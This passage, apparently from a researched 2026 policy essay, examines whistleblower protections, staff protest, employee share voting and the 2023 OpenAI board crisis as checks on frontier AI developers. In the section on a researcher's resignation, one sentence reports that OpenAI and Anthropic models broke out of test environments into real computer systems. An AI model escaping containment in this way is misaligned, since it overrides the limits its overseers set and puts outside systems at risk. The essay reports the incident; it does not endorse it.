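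The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further on paper. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and surveying them anonymously on whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. Another example is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that that person has reasonable grounds to believe. The person does not have to allege a breach of law, and the code counts bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace as retaliation. But because these are examples of a healthy culture rather than separate duties, an employee would find it hard to enforce any one of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

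Google DeepMind's London staff work outside the EU, but British law has protected workers who raise concerns since the late 1990s. Workers are protected if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that raising the concern serves the public interest. They do not have to identify a broken rule, and the protection applies from their first day at work.

### Reports to the securities regulator

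An older American rule, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers AI companies because they have investors. It says that nobody may impede a person from contacting the commission's staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact breaks the rule. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

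The commission can act against an agreement without evidence that it has silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, although it knew of no employee the statement had kept from coming forward. This approach suits exit agreements like OpenAI's old ones.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to the rewards the commission pays for useful tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The commission does not appear to have announced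 any action. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws for decades, also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements. In a later release, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office blamed such agreements across the industry for discouraging disclosures to the government.

The rule is useful only if a safety problem is also a securities problem, which is more likely at a listed company because it must disclose its risks to the public. Anthropic's staff gained a further protection when the company went public in November 2026, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud against shareholders. The Act could protect an engineer who believes Anthropic has misled investors about a model's test results and reports it, but not one who reports a danger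 that the company has described accurately.

### The proposed federal law

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of any company, whatever their job. They could report a problem to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to deal with it.

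The bill covers two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would only need to reasonably believe that what she reported fits one of these definitions.

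An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The two-step burden of proof would be essentially the same as in California. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

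Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. The reasonable-belief standard eases this burden, since the employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But an employee who warns early, before the company has had time to respond, could still struggle to show that she believed it had failed to respond appropriately.

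Gitau and colleagues also found that the bill:

- leaves out violations of state law, so it would not protect someone merely for reporting a breach of SB 53
- leaves out staff of independent evaluators whose employer tests a model in partnership with the developer
- does not mention equity, although courts disagree about whether lost unvested shares count towards compensation
- has no early court orders like California's
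- does not protect disclosures to the public

Omitting equity could be costly, since doubling an engineer's lost salary might replace only a fraction of the value of the shares she forfeits. Gitau and colleagues also want a direct ban on discouraging people from reporting, modelled on the SEC's rule. The bill would make a gag clause unenforceable, but a departing employee who does not know that may obey it anyway.

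Twenty-two groups have endorsed the bill, according to Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can block. It did not pass, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on November 5. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill's final contents at the end of November.

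### Whether Congress could override the states

Congress could also weaken the state protections through preemption, or replacing state law with federal law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described a House draft that would suspend for three years state laws on how developers build AI models. The office of Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Senators discussed blocking states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that those talks had stalled by the end of September.

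In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden SB 53. After safety advocates criticized it, the company said it would update the preemption language, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan has since been reworking the House's main safety bill to override only state laws that are less strict, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, which may help Trahan's version.

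None of these accounts mentions whistleblowers, so the effect on staff would depend on the final wording. SB 53's staff protections are in a different code from its rules for developers, and Congress could override the rules while leaving the protections in place. Even then, if California could no longer require a company to follow its own safety framework, breaking the framework would no longer violate state law, and employees would be protected only when reporting catastrophic dangers. New York's Section 740 is safer from being overridden because it is a general employment law, not a law about AI.

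### Three cases

The table shows how each set of rules applies to three reports that an engineer might make to an authority. The first concerns managers who leave an alarming test result out of a safety report that the law requires. The second concerns the company's lawful release of the network agent. The third concerns the company's release of a model without a test that its own safety framework requires.

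| | Illegal concealment | Lawful but dangerous release | Breach of the company's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, covered employees | Protected | Only if the danger is catastrophic | Protected at large developers |
| California's general law, other employees | Protected | Not protected | Protected at large developers |
| General laws in New York and Illinois | Protected | Protected if the danger to the public is substantial and specific | Protected if the breach is also illegal or dangerous |
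| EU directive | Protected if it breaches the AI Act | Protected if the release may breach the duty to reduce systemic risks | Probably protected if the framework is how the company complies with the Act |
| SEC rule | Protected if investors may have been misled | Rarely protected | Protected if the company may have misled investors about it |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Protected if it breaks federal law | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Not protected on that ground alone |

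Reports of concealment are the easiest to protect in every jurisdiction. An employee's place of work matters most when she objects to a lawful release. The engineer who objected to the network agent would have a good chance of protection in New York but little in California, unless she could show that attackers might exploit the agent to cause damage on the scale of $1 billion.

A company can also change what the third case covers by rewriting its framework. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, for example, reduced what its staff could report to California as a violation. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but doesn't require anyone to approve it.

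### Protection without reconsideration

All of these laws deal mainly with what happens to the person who reports a concern, and do much less about the decision she reported. Under SB 53, a large developer must tell her each month what it has done about her concern, but it can answer that it has done nothing. The directors will see her report within about three months, by which time the model may have been on sale for weeks. None of these laws requires anyone to appoint an independent panel, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, or to explain in writing why the release should go ahead.

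European authorities come closest to having a duty to re-examine a reported concern. They must follow up diligently on a report and tell the reporter what came of it, and the European Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw a model. In California, the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking the state's transparency law, SB 53. But if the release was lawful, SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to stop the sale, even if the attorney general agrees with the engineer's report.

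## Resignations, open letters, unions and staff votes

The laws that protect an engineer from punishment for opposing a release do not stop the release. Unless her company has a rule that makes it reconsider, she has to give it another reason not to go ahead. Few people can train or test the most advanced models, so a developer cannot quickly replace those who leave. Reporters and legislators take notice when employees criticise their own company. A company would also find it much harder to dismiss a thousand critics than one.

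Managers can ignore pressure from resignations, open letters, unions and staff votes. When they do change course, they usually have other reasons as well, so it is hard to measure what any one protest achieved.

### Resignations

An employee who resigns in protest takes scarce skills away from the company and can tell the public why she left. Leaving also costs her money, which gives outsiders some reason to believe her objection is sincere.

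Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024. When he left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI needed a "cultural change", as Time recounted. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do. By the end of the month, OpenAI had disbanded Leike's team and created the Safety and Security Committee, and Leike had joined Anthropic.

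Leike's departure may have led OpenAI to create the new committee sooner, but the company had other reasons to create it. OpenAI announced the committee alongside news that it was training its next major model, and the scandal over its exit agreements had become public earlier that month. Altman also sat on the committee at first, so any concession to Leike was limited.

In the best-known resignation, Jacob Coxon announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to an Associated Press report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development*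 (2026).

His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Other insiders had given similar warnings for years, and Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this one spread so much further. Timing may be part of the reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

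Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested. In response to people who dismiss such warnings as advertising for a powerful product, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Senator Bernie Sanders responded the next day, saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. This probably overstates the letter's influence, since Sanders had already called for AI regulation and the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of the month.

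On September 12, four days after the post, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Coxon's departure may have prompted the promise, but they might have made it anyway. In July, METR had already asked for deeper access after the attack on Hugging Face, and more than a thousand AI company employees had called for tools to slow AI down.

### Whether leaving strengthens a warning

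A resignation probably makes a warning stronger in public and weaker inside the company. The public can see what Coxon gave up, but his former managers no longer have to answer him. He can't read the next risk report or see how the next model behaves in tests, so his inside knowledge will go out of date within months.

How much a company loses when someone resigns depends on that person's job. Leike co-led a team at OpenAI, so the people there who shared his worries lost a senior advocate. Coxon was a researcher with no formal role in checking Anthropic's decisions. Leike joined a competitor, so the field kept his skills.

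A departure can help critics who stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job and his access to the models, and without Coxon's post he might never have had such a large audience. But if all of Coxon's sympathisers had left with him, none would have remained to argue with management.

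Coxon's warning was also general. A regulator or board committee can investigate a claim that somebody skipped a test, but a claim that the whole industry is reckless gives them no particular record to check. A general warning is better suited to changing public opinion than to changing a specific decision.

### Google and Project Maven

Employees who sign a letter together can show managers how many of them object without resigning. The best-documented success was at Google, which agreed in 2017 to work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. In April 2018 The New York Times published a letter in which more than 3,000 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". Gizmodo later reported that about a dozen employees had resigned over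 the project.

On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. The following week, Pichai published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

The protest very likely mattered. According to Gizmodo, Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Giving way was also fairly cheap, because the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although executives had hoped it would lead to much bigger ones. The staff had made a specific demand, so everyone could see whether Google had met it.

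Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The pledge was self-imposed, so no outside body had to agree. Staff had won the earlier change of policy in two months, but gained no say over later changes.

Another protest over military AI followed in 2026, when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. According to Stan (2026), Google later signed a classified deal that allows the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful purpose".

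Differences between the two letters may explain their different results. The 2018 letter had more signatories, and they wanted Google to give up one small contract. The 2026 signatories wanted competing companies to turn down a powerful customer together, and each company could expect a rival to take the work if it refused.

### Pacing the Frontier

"Pacing the Frontier", the largest letter from AI company staff about catastrophic risk, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It sought the ability to slow development rather than an immediate slowdown, and made no demand of the signatories' employers.

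The letter appeared on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatories, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324 signatures. A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, and 70 of the signatories had added a public comment. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, even though their own bosses were signing the letter. Some may have feared for their careers, while others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

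Korbak, Wang and Balesni put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. The senior names came from four companies:

- OpenAI: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist
- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and several co-founders, including Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark
- Google DeepMind: its head of AI safety and alignment
- Meta: Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist

Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was more cautious in its own statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company said it believed the world would need to slow the advance of AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work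 led by the US government.

Management's support gave the letter more weight in Washington, where officials could not easily dismiss it as the complaint of a few unhappy engineers. But that support also makes the letter a poor example of dissent, because employees who signed it were agreeing with their chief executive, and nobody at the company had to change a decision as a result.

The signatories addressed the government because, as Axios explained, they acknowledged that no single developer could realistically slow down by itself. If one company stops for six months and its competitors carry on, it may lose customers and researchers while the danger stays about the same. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down and still choose to race, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A government can change this by requiring all the companies to slow down at once.

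This argument can also excuse inaction. A company can support a general slowdown for years without giving anything up, because the conditions for it never arrive. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would host evaluators but would not slow its development alone. Anthropic did delay a training run by itself a month later, but only by six weeks and on terms it set.

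The letter may have made such steps easier by showing executives that many of their staff would accept a slower pace. There is no good way to test this, since Amodei signed it himself and may have held the same view all along.

### The union effort at Google DeepMind

A union can keep making new demands, whereas an open letter ends once people have signed it. Union members pay for organisers and lawyers, and management has to deal with representatives it did not choose. If talks fail, members can threaten to strike, which is a serious threat when their skills are hard to replace.

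In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in Britain voted by 98 percent to ask Google to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite. Recognition would mean that Google agrees to bargain with the unions as representatives of its workers. It would cover about 1,000 staff tied to the London office, according to Fortune (2026).

The vote followed Google's classified deal with the Pentagon. The staff wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, and to restore the commitment on weapons and surveillance it dropped in 2025. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, told Computer Weekly that the staff were in a strong position to demand an end to military contracts.

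A Google spokesperson told Fortune that there had been no vote to unionise at that stage, and Fortune noted that general employees had not held one. This is compatible with the 98 percent result, which covers only union members and doesn't measure how many other London staff would want a union.

Google then declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The CWU union described the coming talks as a historic first in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (May 20, 2026). Neither side appears to have announced an agreement since.

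If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union with enough support. But British law would then require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not over military contracts or the release of a model. A strike purely over a military contract might also be unprotected, because the law protects industrial action only in disputes mainly about matters such as working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work.

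The unions would therefore have to win their main demands through Google's voluntary agreement or through publicity. Union recognition could still help staff who dissent for other reasons. A safety researcher facing dismissal would have an experienced representative, and the unions could bargain for a rule against punishing people who refuse military work.

### Anthropic's employee shares

Anthropic has given its staff an unusual class of stock that is used only for voting. Class E stock is for employees other than the co-founders and pays them nothing, according to NDTV Profit. Each employee's votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, as thezvi explains. An early engineer who has pledged a lot of shares could therefore outvote many recent recruits.

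Class E gives staff no director of their own. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can together elect the whole board. Class E also doesn't help an engineer who objects to a release, because the board and management decide on releases without a shareholder vote.

Accounts of the prospectus give only general descriptions of what employees vote on: "limited matters" (NDTV Profit), special matters (thezvi) and "specified protections" (Popular AI). These matters seem to include the trust's powers, since thezvi concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

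Employees' power to block a change to the trust depends on how Anthropic counts the votes, which these descriptions leave unclear. If the change needs a separate majority of Class E, staff can block it even when the founders and every outside investor support it. If Anthropic adds the Class E votes to everyone else's, staff can block it only if they hold enough votes to keep the total below the required supermajority.

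A veto would let employees protect the trust, but they could also use their votes to help the founders weaken it. They might do this if the trustees appointed directors who wanted to halt a profitable product, or if employees thought the trustees had misjudged a risk. Class E does not let employees start a change on their own.

Class E expires together with the founders' special share. Employees would then lose their vote at the point when public shareholders gain more influence.

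### The case for staff-elected directors

Employees could have a more direct role if they elected some of the board. Isabelle Ferreras, a Belgian sociologist, makes a broad case for this in *Firms as Political Entities* (2017). She argues that employees invest their labour in a company as shareholders invest money, and live under its decisions every day, yet only shareholders choose who governs it. She proposes two chambers, one elected by staff and one representing shareholders. Top management would answer to both, and major decisions would need a majority in each.

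At an AI developer, an elected staff chamber could refuse to approve a safety framework or a plan to use a dangerous model internally, so management would have to persuade the people who had run the tests. A dissenting engineer could also take her concerns to the chamber's representatives, who would have a reason to listen because they would need her vote.

Under Germany's system of codetermination, employees of large companies elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a separate management board. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 workers and half at those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties, so shareholders can prevail when the two sides are evenly split. The supervisory board must also list types of transactions that need its consent.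 An AI developer with a similar board could put model releases on that list.

Economists have studied codetermination for decades, mostly for its effects on pay and investment. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) studied a German reform that abolished the one-third rule for certain companies founded after August 1994 but kept it for slightly older ones. They compared the two groups and found that worker directors had no effect on wages. Investment, if anything, was higher in companies that had them. This is evidence against the fear that worker directors would raise pay at the expense of investment, but it also suggests that a minority of seats may not change much.

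Giving workers half the board seats may have a larger effect. Gorton and Schmid found in a 2004 study that German companies where workers elected half the board traded at a 31 percent discount to those where workers elected a third. The two groups differ in other ways, so board makeup may not explain the whole discount, but investors could reasonably expect worker directors to put jobs ahead of profit.

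Lin, Schmid and Xuan (2018) found that banks offered better loan terms to companies with strong employee representation. They suggest that workers and banks both want a company to survive and gain little when a risky bet pays off. Employee representation might therefore make an AI developer more cautious.

None of these studies measured whether worker directors make products safer, and Volkswagen is a discouraging case. Employees elected half of its supervisory board during the years when it fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The worker directors may not have known about the fraud, but having them on the board did not expose it. People who breathed the exhaust had no vote, and the worker directors were mainly concerned with the company's German jobs.

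### Whether staff would vote for caution

Many AI company staff would profit from faster growth, which is a problem for proposals to give them more votes. A German car worker mostly receives a wage, which does not rise when the company takes a risk and succeeds. An AI researcher with stock options gains a great deal if the company succeeds and can lose little more than the value of the options if it fails. The finding that worker representation is associated with lower risk may therefore not apply to AI developers.

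In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20 percent of their shares back to the company, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The buyback price valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. By May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, almost 16 times as much, though each share rose by less because the company had issued new ones. Staff who kept their shares would have a strong reason to vote against a long delay. OpenAI's staff also held valuable equity when they campaigned for Altman's return in 2023.

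Financial interest does not determine how people vote. Coxon gave up his equity, and hundreds of people with a stake in AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". But the signatories were supporting a slowdown that would also apply to their competitors. Voting to delay only their own company's model would be a harder test, and AI staff have never had such a vote.

Charity pledges reduce the personal gain. RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that pledges by founders and employees, together with the new company fund, cover roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares. Class E gives the most votes to employees who have pledged to give money away and so will not keep all of the proceeds. They may still want a high share price, because it lets them give more.

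Executives and outside investors, who currently make the decisions, usually own far more of the company than an ordinary engineer does. Staff could therefore be poor judges of their own interests and still be more cautious than the people they would be checking. Trustees without shares would have less of a conflict of interest than either group, but they know less about the models.

A company could reduce the conflict by giving each employee one vote in a secret ballot, barring staff-elected directors from holding shares while in office, and letting the staff chamber withhold consent for a release but not overturn a pause. Under the last rule, employees who cared only about growth could at most approve whatever management proposed. The company would then be about as cautious as before, although executives might cite the staff vote as proof that a release was safe.

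Under the rule, management would still influence who votes, because it hires the staff and can favour applicants who share its wish to move fast. People as worried as Leike or Coxon may also leave before they can vote. Staff-elected directors would probably be most useful alongside independent trustees or outside directors, who would be less tied to the company than employees are and could rely on their staff-elected colleagues to explain what the test results mean.

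## How concentrated decision power affects internal checks

Trusts, safety committees and elected staff chambers would all get their formal power from a company's rules. Their power in practice also depends on who keeps the staff, the money and the computers in a dispute. OpenAI's board, for example, had full formal power over its chief executive, Sam Altman, but after dismissing him on a Friday in November 2023, it had taken him back by the following Wednesday.

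### The board's legal authority

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit business outright at the time. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat. The board had six members:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora
- Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University
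- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur

The votes of four directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, were enough to dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board. He said a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Elon Musk's lawyers paid Schizer for his testimony, but the law firm that OpenAI hired also concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion".

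### What the directors said they had not been told

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. The examples came out later, many of them in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. They include:

- The release of ChatGPT: Toner testified that she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reported that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board "not being very informed".
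- A start-up fund: Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's investment fund.
- A safety review: Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported that Murati did not believe he was telling the truth.
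- The directors themselves: Altman allegedly led one director to believe, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to Transformer.

Toner testified that the board had removed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley explained that the pattern mattered because OpenAI's structure could withstand investor pressure only if its leaders kept the board informed, and the directors had come to have "real doubts" about what the chief executive told them.

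### Altman's account

Altman testified that he was "not trying to deceive the board" and that there had been misunderstandings. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and criticised how the directors had handled it (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also told the jury that he considered himself honest and trustworthy and was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

Some of the examples have fairly innocent explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview built on technology similar to what it already sold to developers, and few people there expected it to become famous. The company has said that Altman held the start-up fund in his name for convenience and had no financial interest in it.

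The dispute over Toner's seat was also not entirely one-sided. In October 2023 she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever, who voted with her a few weeks later, said in a deposition that he had found the paper close to inappropriate for a director and had at one point supported asking her to leave. In March 2024 Altman apologised for how he had dealt with a director he believed was harming the company.

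### Five days in November

The board dismissed Altman on November 17 and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman lost his seat on the board and resigned from the company. McCauley and other directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Murati began working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday, November 20, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Fortune (2023) reported that Nadella promised them the resources they needed.

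OpenAI's employees could now leave for Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to follow Altman there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The share eventually reached 95 percent. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

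Some employees signed for reasons other than confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury she signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a court report carried by Sarkari Forms. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, three of the staff best known for their concern about safety, apparently did not sign, although Leike called on the board to resign.

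After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were still three of the four remaining directors. Nobody had the votes to remove them, so they could have kept Altman out for as long as they liked. Late on November 21, they agreed to his return, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary.

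### The investigation and its limits

Altman's return came with a promise of an independent review. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews (OpenAI, 2023). According to the company's summary, the old board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

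OpenAI published this summary in March 2024 but no full report. Fortune (2024) noted that the company had not explained what caused the loss of trust. The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" means only that the board did not have to dismiss him. A board may still dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, and the lawyers accepted that this board had been free to do so.

Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but a finding that Altman had to leave would have undone the deal that gave them their seats. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. An unnamed person called that "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

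### What the trial added

In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors. But witnesses testifying under oath revealed a good deal about how the board had prepared.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said in his deposition that he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors had left that year, which made such a majority possible. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a form that would disappear, because he thought Altman would find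 a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did not interview the other people named in it. He did not know whether the model in the safety-review episode had gone through the review. He said that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

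Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. Yet she supported his return because she thought the company might fall apart and that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. The board had therefore lost the support of the executive who supplied much of its evidence.

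Nadella testified that the directors never gave him a reason for dismissing Altman. He called their conduct "amateur city" and said he had feared that the staff would leave en masse, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Within 24 hours, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them, according to a separate report by the same outlet. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return, although one of Musk's lawyers called him instrumental in it. Sutskever was offline for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plans.

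After the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

### An argument in four steps

OpenAI's board lost although no one broke its rules or outvoted it. Critics of concentrated power at AI developers can build a more general argument on cases like this:

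1. A check works only if it can withhold something the decision-maker needs.
2. Whoever controls appointments, information, pay and access can weaken several checks at once.
3. At AI developers, few people hold these controls.
4. As AI does more of the work, a refusal by staff costs the company less.

If all four claims are true, internal checks will get weaker over time even if companies leave their charters and committees as they are.

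### What a check can withhold

OpenAI's board could take away Altman's job title. He needed researchers, computing power and money to continue building AI, and by Monday Microsoft had offered him all three. Microsoft also had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology.

The directors could still threaten to let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner said it would be consistent. Her reply shocked people, but a charity that exists to benefit humanity does not have to preserve a company in all circumstances. The threat was weaker because the researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could oversee them.

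Many internal checks work by persuasion, without overseers withholding anything. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own staff reported problems, and no overseer is known to have threatened anyone. But the company's managers agreed with the test results, so the case does not show how well persuasion works when managers disagree.

A harder objection is that almost anything can count as something the decision-maker needs. An outside assessor who publishes an unflattering report damages the company's reputation, which it needs to attract customers and recruits. If reputation counts, the claim is nearly true by definition. It is more useful to say that a check's strength depends on how much the decision-maker would lose by ignoring it, compared with how much they would gain. A bad report might stop a minor product launch but not the launch of a model worth tens of billions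 of dollars.

The board may also have failed more because of its mistakes than because of its position. Directors who had checked the memo, prepared a successor and explained themselves to Microsoft and the staff might have kept Murati and Sutskever on their side. They acted in secret because they feared that Altman would use any warning to stop them. A single case cannot show whether a competent board would have won, but a board that depends on the chief executive's colleagues for both its evidence and its staff has little room for error.

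### Control over several checks at once

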